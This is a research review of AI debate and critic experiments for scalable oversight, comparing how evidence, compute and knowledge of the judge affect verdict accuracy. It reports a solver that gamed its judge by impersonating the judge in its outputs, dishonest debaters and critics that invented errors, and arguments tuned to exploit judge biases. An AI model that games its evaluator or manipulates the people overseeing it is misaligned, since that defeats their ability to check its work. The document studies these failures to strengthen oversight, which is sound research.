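| Model | Drafts per argument | Win rate of the side with more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 against 1 | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% |
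| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% |

Extra drafts helped less when a debater already had several. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a large advantage with 16 drafts against an opponent with one, but GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing by going from 16 to 32. Khan and colleagues suspect this was partly because a setting made the 32 drafts more random. If extra drafts do stop helping at some point, a developer could protect a weaker honest debater by giving it enough compute to reach that point, even if its opponent has more.

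Extra compute could make up for a small difference in strength between models but not a large one. With one draft each, GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 58% of debates. When Claude 2.1 had four drafts and eight critiques, which takes 16 calls to the model per argument, it beat a single-draft GPT-4-Turbo 55% of the time. But GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts won only 42% of its debates against Claude 2.1 with one draft.

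Best-of-N also gave the debater knowledge of the judge, because a copy of the judge picked the drafts. With 16 drafts against one, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 77% of the time with that judge, 73% with Claude 2.1 judging and 64% with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging. Some of this drop may be because the other judges were less discerning. Still, a debater with the same budget but no copy of the judge would probably gain less.

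Choosing among drafts may be especially useful to a dishonest debater. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the dishonest debater's drafts varied more than its ratings of the honest debater's, so the dishonest debater had more weak drafts to discard. Even so, debaters with higher ratings gained more from arguing for the true answer. Extra drafts can therefore help a dishonest debater, but less than they would help an honest opponent given the same number.

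### A smaller effect on other kinds of question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind study, found a weaker relationship between debaters' skill and judge accuracy. It compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 with one draft, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with four drafts. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 cross-play pairings sampled from a range of tasks. The debaters made only opening arguments, so neither side could reply to the other.

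As in the earlier tournament, every debater did better when arguing for the true answer. When the judge could not see the source text, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's skill, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. There was no clear trend on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic questions, and the debaters' ratings were closer together. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge relied less on the debaters when it could work on the question itself.

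This is mildly reassuring for a weaker honest debater, because a judge who can check a claim needs to rely less on how well each side argues. But the study reported accuracy for debates between equals, not how often a stronger dishonest debater beat a weaker honest one. One-round debates may also understate a stronger debater's advantage, since much of its skill might lie in answering objections. The study's Elo formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a given point gap means a smaller difference in skill than under the standard formula.

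Sampling four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Giving both debaters more compute may therefore make debates more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate.

A stronger honest debater would not have prevented every mistake. The team read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge had chosen wrongly, and blamed the judge's reasoning for 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. In the story debates, the most common problem was instead the honest debater's poor choice of evidence. Extra compute for the honest side is likely to help only when the mistakes come from weaknesses in its arguments.

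### A 400-point gap between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 Elo points between the judge and the debaters, rather than between one debater and the other. The gap is in general ability, which the team measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

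Their debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Judges with higher general ratings usually did better, while the debaters' general ratings made little difference to the results. Engels and colleagues expected the latter because when both debaters improve, the liar becomes more persuasive but also faces a better opponent. If only the liar improved, the opponent would not offset that gain.

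The team got the 51.7% success rate, which is barely better than guessing, by extending straight lines fitted to their data. The models they tested were at most 274 points apart. The estimate also assumes the best possible number of intermediate steps, in which trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones, which then oversee the next. The estimate is better evidence that the judge's ability matters than that debate fails at any particular gap.

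### Skill and belief when there is no right answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent across wordings. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

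OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither side had the advantage of arguing for the truth, so this shows how much a difference between models can influence a judge. The judge's own leanings also strongly affected the results. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge favoured the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of repeated judgments, whichever models were arguing.

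All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the result supports it only for debaters who know they are lying. A debater that believes a false answer would get the same benefit, and one assigned a true answer that it thinks is false would be at a disadvantage. Weaker models are likely to hold more false beliefs, so a weaker debater assigned the true answer may more often have to argue for something it doesn't believe.

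When the team asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments side by side, however, it tended to rate those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Arguing insincerely may therefore make a debater lose without making its arguments look worse. When the models could choose a side and were told that the judge's personality clashed with their own opinion, they often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

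Speaking order can create another inequality. When debaters took turns, the judge strongly favoured the one who spoke second in nearly every pairing. The 2024 Google DeepMind study found no significant effect of order, so the effect may depend on the judge or the questions. Where it exists, developers could help a weaker debater by letting it speak second.

### Skill that comes from instructions alone

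Different instructions can also make copies of one model unequal. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 prompts that told a model how to argue, divided among seven styles such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Copies of the model debated using these prompts for 20 generations. In each generation, the team discarded the lower-rated half of the prompts and had a model write new ones based on the rest, except in one style, called inept, where they kept the worst.

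In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the rational prompts reached an average rating of over 750, while the inept ones stayed below 300. By the Elo formula, a debater rated 450 points higher is expected to win about 93% of debates, a larger gap than ordinary prompts would produce.

Higher-rated prompts also led to more accurate judging, but Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between identical copies. In the same run, prompts that used deception overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. Deceptive tactics might do little harm when both sides use them equally well and much more harm when the honest debater has had no practice against them, but the experiment didn't test this.

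### What the experiments leave open

All of these experiments used older models. The arithmetic of rating gaps still applies, but the advantage of arguing for the correct answer may have changed. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and the team had to adjust its instructions to reduce this. If some of the advantage came from a reluctance to lie, it might be smaller for a newer model trained to win debates. But the advantage grew with debaters' skill in the 2024 tournament, so it might be larger for today's models.

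None of the five studies varied one debater's thinking budget (how long it may reason before it speaks) while keeping everything else the same. The best-of-N matches come closest, but they also gave the debater access to the judge's preferences. A cleaner experiment would use the same model for both sides, let one debater reason for longer, and avoid using a copy of the judge to select drafts. It would assign the true answer to each side equally often and report accuracy separately for when the debater with more thinking time defends the true answer and when its opponent does.

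Separate reporting would also greatly reduce the number of debates needed. In the invented example with a 200-point gap, accuracy is 64% when the debaters are equal and 36% when the weaker one is honest. An experimenter would need about 50 debates of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the drop in average accuracy, from 64.0% to 60.4%, would take about 2,900 of each.

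## Experiments that change who holds the evidence, the tools or knowledge of the judge

Researchers have often hidden evidence from the judge, but no published experiment appears to have hidden it from only one debater. The nearest substitute is consultancy, in which one person or AI argues for an answer unopposed. Skilled dishonest advisers misled judges much more often when they had no opponent. Experiments on what debaters know about the judge have also mostly treated both sides alike. In one study with people, however, only one side received persuasive tricks, which shifted verdicts by about nine percentage points.

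### Hiding the story from the judge

Experiments usually give debaters more knowledge than the judge by letting only the debaters read a story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Because the stories were science fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55% confident in either side.

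Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and software highlighted exact quotations. The judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer after every round. The judge also chose when to stop, and lost a few points for each extra round. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Later experiments with AI debaters, including those by Khan and colleagues, by Reedi and colleagues, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), kept this arrangement and gave both debaters the whole story to read. They therefore show how well a judge can do without the evidence, but not what happens when an honest debater has never seen the passage that would settle the question.

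### Consultancy as a debate with one side missing

Consultancy is the most extreme resource gap, because the second side has no evidence, no compute and no chance to speak. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend, and the judge knew this. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge received as much text per round as in a debate.

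Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The average for consultancy hides a large difference between honest and dishonest consultants:

| Who argued | Accuracy with an honest consultant | Accuracy with a dishonest consultant | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 88% | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 78% |

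(The 88% follows from the other figures if half the human consultants were honest.)

With human experts, adding an equally informed opponent lowered judges' accuracy by about four points when the first speaker was honest and raised it by 24 points when the first speaker was lying. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one, so adding an opponent helped little. The GPT-4 result is dated because today's models are much more capable.

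Khan and colleagues found that a second debater also helped judges when the experts were AIs. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, only six points better than with no help.

These comparisons may exaggerate how much debate helps in practice, because a real AI system wouldn't necessarily lie half the time. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also let the AIs choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

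Consultancy also differs from a debate against an opponent with almost no resources. In a consultancy, the judge knows that nobody has checked the consultant's claims. In a debate, the judge might take a weak reply as a sign that the claims are sound, so a very weak opponent could be worse than none. But even an opponent without evidence can ask difficult questions.

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent who could have presented it. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had access to important evidence but didn't use it well. Judges also ended a quarter of the failed debates after one round, before either side could answer the other, which is especially risky for a debater that needs time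 to find a reply.

### What happens as a lone adviser becomes more persuasive

When Khan and colleagues gave consultants, including GPT-4-Turbo, more drafts to choose from, the consultants persuaded judges more often overall and judge accuracy fell. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would produce 50% accuracy, because it defends the right answer half the time.

Extra drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debates between equals, however, the honest side gained more from extra drafts.

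Michael and colleagues' results were in the same direction. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although neither difference was statistically significant.

Making a debater more skilled therefore helps the judge when its opponent is equally skilled and harms the judge when it has no opponent. A developer who keeps improving a coder but not its reviewer moves from the first situation towards the second. Nobody has measured how weak the opponent can become before extra skill in the other debater reduces the judge's accuracy.

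A judge who asks more questions makes up for some of the missing opposition. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants became less persuasive in longer sessions, possibly because asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with them. But taking a majority vote of several AI judgments, which raised accuracy by about four points in debate, slightly lowered it in consultancy, where every judgment is based on the same one-sided case.

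### What checked quotations can and cannot do

Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only quotations that the software had verified. AI judges became less accurate when the team removed the quotations, and more accurate when it removed the debaters' arguments. The arguments evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest side.

This check matters most to a debater with few resources. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a liar could invent an alternative story and the judge could not tell. An honest opponent would have to spend its limited turns denying one invention after another. With the check, software does that work using almost no resources.

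Checking quotations could also hurt a weak honest debater. Weaker models used more inexact or invented quotations, so the judge may discount their evidence even when their answer is right. AI judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, which makes the check less effective against false evidence.

Checking quotations also doesn't reveal evidence that a debater leaves out. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story, more than the two debaters did together, and every highlighted quotation was genuine. Judges still did worse with consultants than in debate, because a dishonest consultant could choose real but misleading passages. Only an opponent who has read the rest of the story can supply the passages left out.

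### If one debater could not see the evidence

Experimenters could easily use the hidden-passage design to test the effect of an evidence gap by giving one debater the whole story and the other a random half.

Michael and colleagues' figures allow a rough guess at the result. If an honest debater that lacks the decisive passage is no more useful than an absent one, judges facing a skilled liar would be right 84% of the time when the honest debater has the passage and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Average accuracy would be 72% if the honest debater has the passage half the time. The true figure could be lower if judges mistake the honest debater's ignorance for a weak case.

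A more capable model probably couldn't make up for missing documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Without the documents, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was between 56.5% and 58.7%, and more capable judges did hardly any better. With the documents, it rose to between 77.5% and 79.5%. The errors contradicted the documents but not the rest of the text, so checking the text for consistency couldn't reveal them.

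A debater without the source would face the same difficulty. It would also make many false accusations, since the judges wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the documents and 15% with them. How much seeing the source helps depends on the material. On one set of dialogues, it raised balanced accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.9%.

### Giving the debaters a calculator

Experiments with tools have also created a gap between the debaters and the judge, not between the debaters themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used 100 school mathematics problems and gave a calculator to some of the arguing models but never to the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

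Their main measure compares the reward for arguing the true answer with the reward for arguing the false one. By their formula, half the score is the difference between how strongly the judge believes the two arguments:

| Procedure | How much more the judge believed the true side |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 percentage points |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 61 points |
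| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |

A judge that could question a lone adviser was much easier to mislead than one shown a single argument. A judge's own questions are therefore a poor substitute for an opponent, at least when the judge is a weak model.

These scores combine models with and without calculators, so they don't show how much the calculators helped. The choice of wrong answers would also have hidden much of this benefit. The team asked a model to write wrong solutions with conceptual mistakes, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic mistakes. A debater without a calculator might have done nearly as well on such problems.

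### Arguments chosen to suit the judge

Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters probably gained part of their advantage because a copy of the judge selected their arguments. But in debates between equals, extra drafts also improved the accuracy of judges whose preferences had not influenced the selection, so the arguments must have been better in ways that several judges recognised.

GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, which a debater could exploit. In a small tournament between debaters writing about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, longer arguments earned higher ratings, so Khan and colleagues rejected arguments outside 70 to 150 words. A strict limit protects a debater that doesn't know about this preference, because its better-informed opponent can't write much more than it does.

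AI judges also favoured answers in certain positions. When the team swapped the labels A and B without changing the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. The team therefore had every debate judged twice, once in each order. People showed very little of this bias in debates, so a debater who had studied only AI judges could overestimate how much a favoured position would help with a human judge.

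### Persuasive tricks on one side only

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing one-sided knowledge of the judge. The researchers generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewrites anchored the reader with information introduced early, used logical fallacies, added jargon or made the arguments longer.

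Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

Before showing the tricks to people, the team tested them on six AI models. It kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in the intended direction and none changed the other way. A dishonest debater could likewise practise on cheap AI judges to find arguments that also persuade people.

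For two evenly matched debaters, a shift of 8.6 percentage points is worth about 60 Elo points. Honesty seemed to be worth about 200 Elo points in Khan and colleagues' debates with AI judges, so such tricks alone would seldom have beaten an equally skilled honest debater there. Liu and colleagues' detective debates were much harder to judge, with overall accuracy of only about 50%, and a small advantage can decide debates that close.

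Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so it never pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The result therefore applies to an opponent that doesn't notice the manipulation, which is realistic if it is much weaker. A capable opponent might reduce the effect by exposing the manipulation. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

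Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' experiments favoured the second speaker, so developers who want to use speaking order to help a weaker honest debater would need to measure its effect for each judge.

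### Judges who already have strong beliefs

A well-informed debater could also exploit a judge's existing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

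Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also report results by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge. Combining these groups gives the accuracy with an honest and a dishonest adviser:

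| Judges | Honest adviser alone | Dishonest adviser alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 47% | 69% |
| All | 84% | 37% | 70% |

Judges who heard only a dishonest adviser were far less accurate than if they had guessed. The adviser changed the minds of about half the judges who had started with the right answer. An honest adviser was more persuasive, correcting about three-quarters of those who had started with the wrong answer. Adding an equal opponent raised accuracy from 37% to 70% when the adviser was dishonest, but lowered it by 14 points when the adviser was honest.

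Two features of the study probably make debate look more effective than it is. All the judges did the consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The evidence also favoured the honest side, because the researchers easily found web sources supporting the true version of each claim but often had to search unreliable sites for sources supporting the false one. A dishonest debater with better documents than its opponent might do considerably better.

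*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* supports the main finding with a cleaner design, in which each participant judged only one session. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic, and the debaters didn't know what the judges believed. Debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged.

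Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when debaters know the judge's beliefs, but only with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o, the judge, the background and opinions of their human participants. In some debates, both debaters also received this profile, with instructions to use it to their advantage. The judge was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the profile and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowledge of the judge did not measurably reduce accuracy when both sides had it. Giving the profile only to the debater defending the false answer would be a simple change, and would test the case that matters most here.

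## How weak a critic can be and still help the judge

In principle, a critic can be much weaker than the AI whose work it reviews (the proposer) and still help, provided it points to something that the judge would have missed and can check. Experiments from 2026 partly support this. Critics helped a lot when they were clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and added nothing when they were no better. But in almost all of these experiments the critic was a copy of the proposer, so the results don't show how much weaker than the proposer a critic can be and still help.

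### When the judge can see everything

If the judge hasn't read the story, any debater who has can offer something new. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped less when the judge had the same material as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate still helps, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

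The proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. The critic, a copy of the same model, read the solution and could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family saw the problem, the solution and both arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from adding the critic |
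|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

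The gains are in macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

This measure can exaggerate the benefit of debate because it rewards judges for approving and rejecting answers about equally often. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. One approves half the answers and scores 50. The other approves 90% of them and scores 40, although both are right half the time. A proposer arguing alone makes judges more inclined to approve, so a critic could raise the score just by making them approve less often. But then they would also reject more correct answers. In the three pairings that gained, approvals of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points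 while rejections of correct answers hardly changed, so the critics seem to have helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

The gain on the first code pairing also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### The critic has to beat the judge, not the proposer

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't explain which pairings gained. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, relative to that of a judge who saw only the solution, was a better predictor. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

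A critic with few resources might be poor at solving problems but still useful for checking solutions, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Models that could solve 60% to 74% of the problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked a solution. But the critics in the two pairings that gained nothing were also better at checking than at solving, so this advantage alone is not enough.

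The judge also has to test what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' reasoning in cases where the verdict was right. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges worked through the problem independently at least 78% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. A weak critic can therefore lead a judge to do less of its own reasoning without making it better informed.

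The two conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The critic and the judge also changed together from one pairing to the next. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

The critic's first message produced the whole gain. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A critic with a small budget may therefore do best to use it on one good objection. However, the proposer in these debates was defending an answer it had reached itself, not trying to deceive anyone. A dishonest proposer with more resources might have used its later turns to explain the objection away.

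On code, adding a second independent advocate for the proposer's side didn't close the gap with debate. The judge needed a separate check on the answer, which more argument for the same side didn't provide.

### Checking the critic or taking its word

A critic could in theory be less accurate than the judge and still help. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong. The judge alone accepts all 60 right answers and catches 20 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%. A poor critic disputes 30 of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones. If the judge always followed the critic, accuracy would fall to 40%. But if the judge can reliably check each objection, and five of the critic's ten valid objections concern errors the judge had missed, accuracy rises to 85%.

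The judges in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings did not combine knowledge in this way. They scored within three points of the critic, which suggests they mostly came to share its view. The judge and critic were also from the same model family, so they may have had similar blind spots. A weaker critic from another family might catch different errors, but this experiment did not test one.

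A critic can also help without finding the exact error, if it tells the judge where to look. Suppose a false argument has ten steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. A judge who picks at random finds the error 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the judge confirms a correct step and may trust the false conclusion more than before. If the critic can narrow the error down to three steps, the judge's chance of finding it rises to 33%.

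In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues told some critics to name the part of the solution that most needed the judge's attention if they could find no mistake. They told others to be honest and confirm correct solutions. Both groups learned to attack every solution they were given, because they received more reward when the solver lost.

The way developers reward a weak critic may therefore determine how it fails. Elasky and colleagues' critics, which were free to agree, mostly erred by approving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues' critics, which were rewarded for winning, rarely conceded late in training and often quibbled over the wording of the question. A judge should be suspicious when the first kind of critic raises no objection, and has to check every objection the second kind raises.

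### Why other AI judges gained little

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported less encouraging results from other experiments in which the judge could see everything. Debate did not meaningfully improve verdicts compared with a proposer arguing alone. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge, on code and logic problems. In some debates, the debaters could choose the best of four drafts for each speech. The Qwen proposer was right in 67% of the code debates but only 6% of the logic debates. These models were weaker than most of those in the later study, so the results are consistent with the critic or the judge needing a minimum level of ability, but they can't show which of the two was too weak.

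*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* seems to contradict the later study by Elasky and colleagues more directly. Its debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 covered 100 pairs of true and false claims. The researchers tested 507 people in five experiments and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. These are some of the results for single judges to whom the researchers had given no particular beliefs:

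| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant.

Most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so a debater had little to tell them. People had much more to learn, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. The paper gives a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that the critic needs an advantage over the judge.

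How much a critic helps also depends on the kind of question. A judge who doubts an objection to a program can run through the example in the objection, but a judge who hears two accounts of aviation policy in the 1970s can't tell by reasoning which is true. The debate setup also ensures that one of those accounts is false, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer.

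The two studies also use different baselines. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with a proposer arguing alone, while the table above compares it with the judge's own first answer. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after hearing a lone adviser, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate looks roughly neutral compared with a lone adviser, although this judge would have done better with no help.

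### Training a solver against a critic

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used a critic to improve a model's training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training and ruled on each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

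Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less accurate.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak:

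| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the solver lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the correct answers. The gain at the peak was only two percentage points. The stability may matter more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

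Accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training. The critic seems to have stopped improving earlier, at about 25%. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off below what the correct answers could achieve.

The critic did not clearly have fewer resources than the other side. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic's private reasoning could be any length and only its visible text had a limit. It also answered second, so it could tailor its attack to a finished solution. Each role received about half of the training examples. Debate took more training steps to peak than the judge alone, partly because the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

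The study comes closest to testing the critic's resources when it varies the word limit. Kenton and colleagues report similar peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. A critic limited to 50 words was therefore about as useful as one allowed 150, at least for mathematics, where one sentence can often identify a mistake. With only one run at each limit, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

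Falling behind during training appears to be a more serious handicap, since critics that did not train alongside the solver did not help. The solver may have learned to get past a critic that never changed, but these critics could also have been less suitable for other reasons.

The solver improved even when the critic was dishonest. The team told some critics to mislead a weakened judge, and these critics invented arithmetic errors and bluffed throughout training. The judge often believed them and became less accurate, but the solver's accuracy rose to about the same peak, presumably because correct solutions still won more often than wrong ones. Developers can tolerate such a critic if they use debate only for training and discard the critic afterwards, but not if someone relies on the judge's verdict.

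In an earlier experiment, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. They assigned the debaters true or false answers at random, and the training made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver find its own answer and measured whether it improved. Both teams trained debaters against copies of themselves, so neither measured the effect of a resource gap.

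Training a critic harder may not help much. Gould and colleagues (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising that critic added little. This is encouraging for developers who have only a modest critic, though a critic facing a skilled liar may need more training.

### Looking for the disagreement together

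Some researchers think the problem is that the debaters compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two AI advisers each answer the question alone. If the advisers disagree, they look for the point their disagreement depends on, called the crux, and argue about that. After each exchange, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then judges.

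The team used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the advisers disagreed and one of them was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average results:

| Procedure | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
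| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

On average, the better adviser in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions and the other on 35.4%. A judge who knew which adviser was better and always agreed with it would have beaten every procedure in the table.

This inequality does not explain why the joint search beat debate. It was almost the same in both pairs, but the joint search won by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 and by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well each adviser's confidence matched its accuracy. Their proof that a joint search works better for a weak judge doesn't require unequal advisers either.

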